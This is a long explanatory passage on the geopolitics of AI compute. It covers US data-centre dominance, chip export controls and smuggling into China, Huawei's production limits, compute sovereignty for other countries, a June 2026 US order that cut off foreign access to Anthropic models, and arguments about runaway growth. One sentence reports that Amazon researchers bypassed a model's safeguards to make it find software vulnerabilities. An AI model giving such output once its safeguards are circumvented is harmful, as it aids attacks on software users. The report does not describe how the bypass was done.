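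Some of the new capacity will be built outside the United States. The Federal Reserve's data include clusters that companies and governments had announced by mid-2025, but leave out China because its plans are too poorly documented. Excluding China, the United States had 83 per cent of existing capacity in July 2025. Its share would be about 85 per cent at the end of 2027 and 54 per cent by 2030. The 2030 figure is weak evidence because developers often abandon projects and some of those counted had no completion date. War can also disrupt such plans. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but would probably not derail the expansion as a whole.

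If companies build these foreign data centres, compute will become less concentrated by location but not necessarily by ownership. American hyperscalers already build many of their data centres abroad, and each new one in the Gulf or South-East Asia would reduce the share of chips located in America while increasing the share that American companies own.

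## Export controls, smuggling and China's own chips

The United States has about seven times as much compute located within its borders as China does, partly because of deliberate policy. Since October 2022 it has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking machines to named countries, to restrict China's supply of AI chips. Compute could stay concentrated for many years if the controls work. But if chips reach China despite the controls, or if China learns to make its own in bulk, the American lead may not last long enough to base a strategy on.

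### Where the United States can cut off supply

American control over chips starts with their design, because Nvidia and most other leading designers are American and have to follow American law wherever their contractors make the chips. But Chinese firms can also design chips, as Huawei does.

Making chips is harder than designing them because it requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines. To print fine circuits with these, it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and expensive. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI found that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre,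 about half as many as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for the extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

Chipmaking machines also need maintenance. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026). China can therefore keep using machines it can no longer buy.

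The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. American officials can restrict TSMC's sales because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology. The restriction came too late to stop Huawei from building up a stock of TSMC processors. Analysts who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States restricted that memory in December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

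Finished chips are harder to control than factories because they are small, valuable and can be resold by a buyer in a third country. Remote use is even harder to stop. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

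Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted exports of chipmaking machines and exports to particular companies, such as Huawei. That month it began restricting exports of every chip above certain performance limits, and it tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it is much better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s.

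The Trump administration first tightened export controls, then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It let sales resume in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there.

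Few H200s seem to have reached China under this arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes shipments stalled by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted domestic chips. In December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s, though the company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

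The newest rule covers remote use of chips, which American law had generally allowed. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A data-centre operator may also need a licence before it starts renting such a company chips it already has. Inspectors would have to identify who is behind each customer account, which is harder than identifying who bought a server.

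Congress may soon write some of the controls into law. By 4 December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had passed the final version.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Officials would still decide on H200 sales case by case. The original House bill would have given Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, which a president can veto.
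- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location.
- The MATCH Act would ban sales of the better DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, and would cut off spare parts and servicing for their factories. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington extended its own rules to their companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains.

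In July, Beijing denounced the planned US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act could do the most to slow Chinese chip production, but it depends on the Netherlands and Japan giving up business with China. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

### How many chips get through

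Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, or about as much as xAI had at the time.

The researchers estimated this from both ends of the trade. On the export side, they added up the chips allegedly diverted in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven,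 so the researchers reduced the total to account for false claims and for chips that may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate from the Chinese side is the number of dealers multiplied by the number of chips each might sell, plus an amount for buyers who import without a dealer. It is based on an assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median is 700,000 chips.

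The two estimates agree fairly well, but they share some cases, and both rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. The researchers chose the detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate is 10 per cent instead of 80, the export-side estimate is eight times as high. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 offers limited support, because it and the Epoch AI model both build on the same study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

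Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though the smuggling estimate probably already includes many of these chips. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, since two customs services can classify the same goods differently.

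C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found further cases in six months of government records and thinks the true number is almost certainly higher. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China but said Nvidia had never knowingly broken the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

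Even a small leak of chips to China can greatly reduce the American lead, because China makes so few of its own. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, of which 5.17 million would stay with American users, while China would produce the equivalent of only 167,000.

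| Chips that China gets from American companies in 2026 | Ratio of new American to new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| None | 31 to 1 |
| 4% of planned output, smuggled | 12 to 1 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output, bought legally | 4 to 1 |

In the smuggling case, China gets about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it makes itself, so its supply grows 2.7 times while American users lose almost nothing. IFP favours strict controls, and its legal-sales case concerns the B30A, a chip Nvidia had not released. But the arithmetic is simple and implies that enforcement matters almost as much as the rules.

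### What Huawei can make

China could do without foreign chips if Huawei made enough. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, just under 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents expected from Nvidia.

Huawei needs imported parts to produce even that much. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and about 510,000 use foreign memory from the stockpile or from smugglers. The other 750,000 are 950PR chips, which use slower and cheaper memory. Huawei designed the 950PR to process a model's input, which needs less memory speed, and keeps its scarce fast memory for chips that generate the output. This workaround probably helped Huawei beat expectations. In October 2025 IFP collected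 forecasts that put Huawei's 2026 output at only 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, it would make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. This estimate is closer to a lower bound than a prediction, because it leaves out smuggled memory and cheaper substitutes. Measured by memory speed, which is a better guide to how many AI agents the chips could run, Huawei's share in the same scenario would be 3.2 per cent.

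More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing capacity per gigabyte will grow from about threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply it in 2028, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would make China a large producer, but Nvidia should pass that level years earlier.

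These ratios compare two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and other Chinese designers also make AI chips.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger gives a rough check on the production figures. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to measure its cooling equipment, then estimated how much heat the equipment could remove and, from that, how much power the computers use. They then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* adds that they compared the power estimate with the site's electrical substation and backup generators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2.

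The largest AI data centre in the world was about that size in August 2024, so Horinger is roughly two years behind. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but it also finds that the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will have about 2 per cent of the record capacity by then. The gap is a sign that China is short of chips, but it doesn't measure the country's total compute, because China can spread its chips over more sites.

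### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

The American lead looks very different depending on what is compared.

| Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|
| Speed of one chip, Nvidia and Huawei | 3–4 years |
| Output of AI chips in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 to 1 |
| Compute for training models | about 16 to 1 |
| Capability of the best models | about 6.5 months |

The last two figures are IFP's, as reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so the best open-weight models are probably behind by a similar amount.

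A large lead in chips can amount to a lead of only a few months, because models improve with each multiplication of training compute rather than with each extra chip. If the leaders' effective compute, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, grows about thirteenfold a year, a rival with a sixteenth as much is 13 months behind. The rival also has an easier job because it can copy methods the leaders found through expensive trial and error.

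The 6.5-month lag is an average over many abilities, and it can be longer in some. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. On the usual scoring formula, people would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. But when American and British officials tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, they found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. American critics accuse its developer, Moonshot, of training it partly on restricted chips in third countries. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. If they are true, leaks in the controls partly explain the small gap between American and Chinese models.

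Copying a model does not provide chips to run it on, so a country with a sixteenth as many chips of the same kind can run only a sixteenth as many agents. Training also uses chips that could be running agents. Suppose the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and trains with 3 million, while the follower has 1 million and trains with half of them. The follower has narrowed the gap in training compute from ten to one to six to one, but the leader has 14 times as many chips left for agents.

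Chinese companies appear to feel this limit. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company did "not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chinese models handle a lot of traffic on OpenRouter, but that is weak evidence about Chinese chips, since anyone can run an open model on American hardware.

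Denying China chips has therefore limited the size of its AI workforce more than its quality. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both describe what a country could do with a three-year lead, which is more than five times China's measured lag in models. A country could still have many more AI workers than its rival, but the value of that advantage depends on how well it can use additional workers of similar skill.

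### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. There is evidence for this. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative to big US tech* reports that DeepSeek announced in September that it was replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's in its own infrastructure.

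Customers like DeepSeek are valuable to Huawei because software is its other major weakness. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Nvidia's software improved partly because demanding developers kept finding faults in it. If Chinese developers now do the same for Huawei, they could get more work out of each chip than its rated speed suggests.

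American companies could also lose money they would have spent on research. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that a complete break with China would cut American chipmakers' research spending by about 24 per cent, or $14 billion. The estimate covers every kind of chip, so controls on AI chips alone would reduce research spending by much less.

IFP replies that more demand does not help Huawei much, because Huawei lacks the machines and memory to meet existing demand. It also argues that Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington did. China restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed sales again, which supports this second argument.

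The reply is convincing for the next few years, while factory capacity limits how many chips Huawei can make. It is weaker for the 2030s, when Huawei may have more memory, better software and customers who have stopped using Nvidia's chips. A ban on chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to serve them, so the United States would run the greatest risk of strengthening Huawei if it banned only chips.

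### Dependence on both sides

China can retaliate because American industry needs Chinese materials. After earlier American restrictions, China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that Nvidia had to resume sales to China so that those shipments would restart. The United States has therefore already relaxed some of its chip controls to get materials it needed more urgently.

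China would nevertheless suffer more from a general shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace chips into the products that contain them. A shortage that stops a car factory, for example, also hurts the firms that sell it steel. China assembles much of the world's electronics, which probably explains part of the difference. The ratio compares whole economies, so it does not show which country would lose more AI workers.

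The United States depends heavily on Taiwan for AI chips. ITIF (2025) cites a study for the US International Trade Commission which estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips. The American share was zero in 2022, though TSMC has since begun production in Arizona. The study found that a major disruption could raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59 per cent. The military research organisation RAND concludes in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* that, without more factories elsewhere, there are generally no good options for responding if China takes over Taiwan, even peacefully.

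A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world far more than the lost chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost at about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global GDP (Insurance Journal, 2026).

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, those already in American data centres would keep running. At the rate Epoch AI projects for 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory, Huawei would need more than 20 years to match Nvidia's 2026 output alone. American AI computing capacity would therefore stop growing, but China would take a long time to overtake it. Chips wear out within years, however, so a long interruption would shrink American capacity unless factories elsewhere could replace them.

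## Countries that depend on other countries' data centres

The some 190 countries other than the United States and China share less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. Most of them will have to rent much of the AI workforce they use. Renting can give them most of the economic benefit, but the supplier or its government can cut off access. In June 2026, for example, an American government order made two leading models unavailable to users everywhere for almost three weeks.

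### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments that want to avoid such dependence talk about compute sovereignty. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The third level matters because a country that owns a data centre may still need a foreign company to replace the chips when they wear out.

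Researchers took a census of nine public cloud providers, companies that rent computing to anyone who pays. Three are American, three Chinese and three European, and together they have about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips.

| Level | Countries that reach it |
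|---|---|
| AI data centres on national territory | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training and 9 only to inference |
| Data centres owned by domestic companies | United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chips supplied by domestic companies | United States and China |

American and Chinese companies design nearly all the world's AI chips, which explains the last row. Even the United States reaches the level in that row only if American-designed chips made in Taiwan count as American.

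In South America only Brazil had any of these AI regions, and in Africa only South Africa. The shortage goes beyond AI chips. The World Bank found that in 2024 the United States had 200 times as many secure internet servers per head as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one.

The census shows where the large providers operate, but not how much computing capacity they have there. It counted 26 AI regions in the United States and 22 in China, although the United States has about seven times as much capacity. It also leaves out small local providers and the data centres that companies build for themselves, so some countries may own more capacity than the table implies.

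### Renting workers as a kind of trade

A German bank that rents AI agents running in Virginia is importing a service, just as it would be if it hired an American consultancy. The bank's extra output counts towards German GDP, and the rent goes to the United States. In 2025, an hour's worth of debugging cost at least $50 from an engineer and at most $10 from GPT-5, so the customer saved at least 80 per cent. Customers save this much only while suppliers compete, because a monopolist could charge nearly $50 for the same work. The supplier's government could also take a share, as the Trump administration arranged to do with Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

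Countries have long relied on foreigners for things they could hardly do without. AI agents rented from abroad differ from the older cases mainly in how quickly a country can lose access to them.

| What the country imports | Who can cut it off | How fast | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Exporting states, or a navy that blocks the route | Weeks | Stocks, then other sellers |
| Migrant workers | Their home government, or the workers themselves | Months | Workers from elsewhere, or citizens after training |
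| An ally's troops | The ally's government | Weeks to months | A larger army of its own, after years |
| Rented AI agents | The supplier or its government | Hours | Another model, within days if chips are free |

Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that producers of computing power could gain influence over world affairs similar to that of oil producers. Oil importers can build up stocks, and members of the International Energy Agency must hold enough to cover 90 days of net imports, but the work that AI agents would do next month can't be stored in advance. The nearest thing to a stockpile is a domestic data centre with an open-weight model stored there. It lasts longer than an oil reserve because chips keep working for years after the seller stops deliveries.

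Migrant workers are safer for a country to rely on than rented AI agents because they live there, and many would refuse to leave if their home government called them back. An ally's troops are more like rented agents, because they take orders from another government. A country that relies on them for decades may let its own army shrink, just as a firm that relies on agents may dismiss the people who could do the work without them. Unlike agents running in Virginia, however, troops stationed in the host country share its danger, which gives their government a reason to defend it.

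### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The company could not reliably check nationality at once, so it cut off all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order also affected customers who rented the models through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

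Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) points out that the order made no exemption for allies and allowed no appeal. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The US government cited security as the reason for the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which has an interest in the dispute, says that weaker models could find the same ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out because the government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the most likely legal basis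 is a law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one as broad as this.

At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that the administration had approved (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

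Foreign customers temporarily lost access to the best model, but they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. An order covering every American model would harm them far more. It would also do more harm to the United States, since American suppliers would lose their foreign income and perhaps their customers. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors were already warning in June of an opening for Chinese open models. But part of the harm to Americans came from Anthropic's inability to tell which users were foreign. If suppliers learn to verify nationality, a future government could cut off foreigners alone, with less harm to Americans.

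### Building at home

Worldwide spending on "sovereign AI" will reportedly pass $100 billion in 2026 (The Korea Times, *Who controls data controls the future*, 2026). That combined total for all the countries concerned is about a tenth of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres.

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of autonomy. The lowest only requires data to be stored in Europe, while the highest requires the provider to disclose its whole software supply chain and show that no outside country can interfere. The act also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity by the 2030s. An earlier law to promote chipmaking mobilised more than €52 billion of public and private money, but Europe still has no cloud company that can compete with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

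Funding more data centres may not end this dependence. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes the German translation company DeepL, which used to advertise that it processed customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told customers that it would also use Amazon's, because large firms wanted the same fast service everywhere and DeepL's data centre in Sweden could not provide that for live speech. Kaltheuner and Saari expect a similar problem with the EU's planned "gigafactories", which would train European models that then run on American clouds. If Europe builds capacity for inference too, only the leading American AI companies may be large enough to fill it. This is a good objection to the claim that such projects will create European competitors. It is a weaker objection to building them for security, because a European owner with an American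 tenant could still take the chips back in an emergency and run an open model on them.

Britain's £1.1 billion compute strategy equals about half a day of the world's current spending on AI infrastructure. It includes £400 million for specialist chips. If Britain spent all of that on Nvidia's newest chips, at around $50,000 each, it would get roughly 10,000 of them. That could be enough to run 10,000 to 50,000 AI agents on a leading model, at one to five agents per chip.

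*On Sovereign Compute*, from the commercial newsletter ornncompute, reports that India has made over 38,000 AI chips available through its national programme and that Canada has committed $2 billion. If each Indian chip matched an H100, the programme would have about 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That could be very useful to Indian universities and start-ups, but it would add very little to the labour force of a country with more than 1.4 billion people.

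### Hosting foreign data centres

The Gulf states have money and energy, and are using both to attract American chips. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans up to 500 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia, according to *The Sovereign AI Stack* (Perera, 2026). At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be around 460,000 H100-equivalents, many times the number in the Indian programme. Data centres in the region are also exposed to attack, and Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's in March 2026.

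A host country gains rent, some jobs and the power to switch off the electricity, but it gives up land, water and energy that other industries could use. It may also have little control over the AI agents running there. If a host government seized an American data centre in a dispute, the operator could disable its software remotely and stop sending updates and spare parts. The government would still have the chips, but it would have to find its own model and engineers.

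American rules also make it harder for a host to move from the first level of sovereignty to the second. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence that Microsoft does not need for a data centre in the same country.

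The same rule also limits a host's choice of customers. It restricts renting to a Chinese company once a data centre supplies that company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a very small data centre by current standards.

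American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services, with local storage and sometimes local staff. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products increase local control but often rearrange dependence instead of reducing it. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, explains that customers get more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. The US CLOUD Act also lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, reports that a guide grading seven hyperscalers on control found that none had solved this problem.

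### Open models and shared capacity

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest protection against a cut-off, because nobody can revoke a file the country already has. The best open models are probably about half a year behind the best American ones, which is tolerable for most office work. Running them can take more than one AI chip, since Kimi K2.6's weights alone exceed the memory of any single chip now on sale. If India's 38,000 chips performed as well as the H200 in Nvidia's tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 53,000 agents. Small models run on much cheaper machines but can do less.

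Countries that rely on open models also rely on the developers, most of whom are now Chinese. The developers cannot withdraw models they have already released, but they can stop releasing new ones. If they did, and progress elsewhere continued at its present rate, a model half a year behind the most advanced ones would be two years behind after eighteen months.

Middle powers could share the cost of a reserve of compute. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that they pool just enough to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build every part of the industry. It argues that a foreign supplier can ignore a country's AI rules if the country has no alternative. A pool would also have fewer idle chips than many small national clouds, since its members would be busy at different hours. In a crisis, however, every member would want the chips at once, and it would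 be hard to decide who gets them. Whatever the members had agreed, the host country would control any data centre on its territory, as France would control one in France.

### Bargaining with a needed input

A few countries without large AI fleets control something those fleets need. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and, according to ornncompute, has committed ¥10 trillion to its own industry. ciphertalk argues in *Sovereign Compute* that no country, including the United States, will hold every layer, so each has to choose which to own, share and rent.

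The Netherlands and South Korea have influence because they supply chipmaking machines and memory, but it works slowly. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, existing factories would keep making chips, and American data centres would be barely affected for months. The United States could withdraw its AI models from Dutch users the same day. American pressure on the Netherlands has also worked better so far than Dutch pressure on the United States, and is part of the reason the Dutch restrict ASML's sales to China. South Korea may have the best position for the next few years, because memory is so scarce. It would do better to offer guaranteed deliveries in exchange for guaranteed access to American models than to threaten an embargo, which would hurt its own largest companies first and send customers to Micron, the American supplier.

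### The American offer

While it was restricting some exports, the US government was organising others through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies can apply to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and software applications. They had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*).

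American trade officials will present the selected packages to foreign governments, and the packages will get priority access to federal financing, but selection does not bring a contract. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, started a programme for AI exports in May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). One purpose is to win customers who might otherwise buy from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

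Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the US government to use the programme as economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that companies would make anyway. A complete package is convenient for the buyer but risky, because the chips, the models and the security software all come under one country's law. Since 30 November, a second route has been open for deals that need only some of these layers. A buyer could use it to combine American chips with its own cloud company and an open model. That combination would be harder for any one government to switch off.

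### Whether buying access is enough

For most countries the economic case for renting is strong. Chips lose value quickly and AI work keeps getting cheaper, so a government that builds slowly may end up owning expensive capacity it could have rented for much less. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that a country that fails to adopt AI risks losing some of its sovereignty to those that do. Waiting for a national alternative is therefore risky too. Lehdonvirta says one option for Britain is to rely on American clouds and manage the dependence politically. Even GCHQ and MI5, two of Britain's intelligence agencies, reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's platform (Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*).

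A short interruption could also cost a country less than building its own capacity to avoid one. Suppose rented agents produced a tenth of the country's output and all became unavailable for 19 days, about as long as the June cut-off, with nothing to replace them. The direct loss would be about half a per cent of a year's GDP. If having its own capacity cost 1 per cent of GDP a year more than renting, the country would be better off renting even if such an interruption happened every year.

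The calculation leaves out what happens when firms have dismissed the people who used to do the work. If access were then cut off, hospitals or payment systems might stop altogether, and the loss would be much greater than the agents' share of output. The calculation also assumes that access returns. In a war or a severe shortage, the supplier's government would probably serve its own army and companies first, and a country that rents computing capacity could wait years.

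A supplier may be able to win concessions just by threatening to cut off access. China got American officials to relax their chip controls by withholding rare earths, and a country that needed American AI agents every hour would have less time to resist than the United States did. Its government might give way on a tariff or a military base without any public threat. The rented agents could still make the country richer and better armed relative to other countries, but only for purposes the supplier would tolerate.

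A modest reserve of chips would remove much of this pressure. Britain's 10,000 chips could run over half a million agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro if they matched the performance in Nvidia's test, which was rather undemanding. Even a fifth of that number might keep tax collection, hospitals and military logistics going while the government negotiated, provided that officials had already installed the model and practised switching to it.

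## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Renting AI workers can make a country richer, but the country that owns them may gain more. If those gains also let the owner grow faster, its lead would widen every year and the others might never catch up. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves out what other countries might do by force to stop the leader.

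### Why a lead might widen

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. If American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times British output in a century, although both will be much larger.

Countries can already use their output to buy more machines, but they can't add workers in the same way, so each extra machine adds less when there are too few people to run it. AGI and capable robots would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of extra people, and what they produced would pay for more chips and robots.

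By itself this loop gives fast but steady growth, because twice as many machines and workers produce twice as much and build twice as many new ones. The growth rate itself rises only if technology keeps improving too, so that each new robot produces more than the last one did. A bigger economy can pay for more research and so improve its technology faster. Together these effects could produce what Davidson calls superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates it with this equation:

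Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two economies start at 25 and 20, and k is 0.001.

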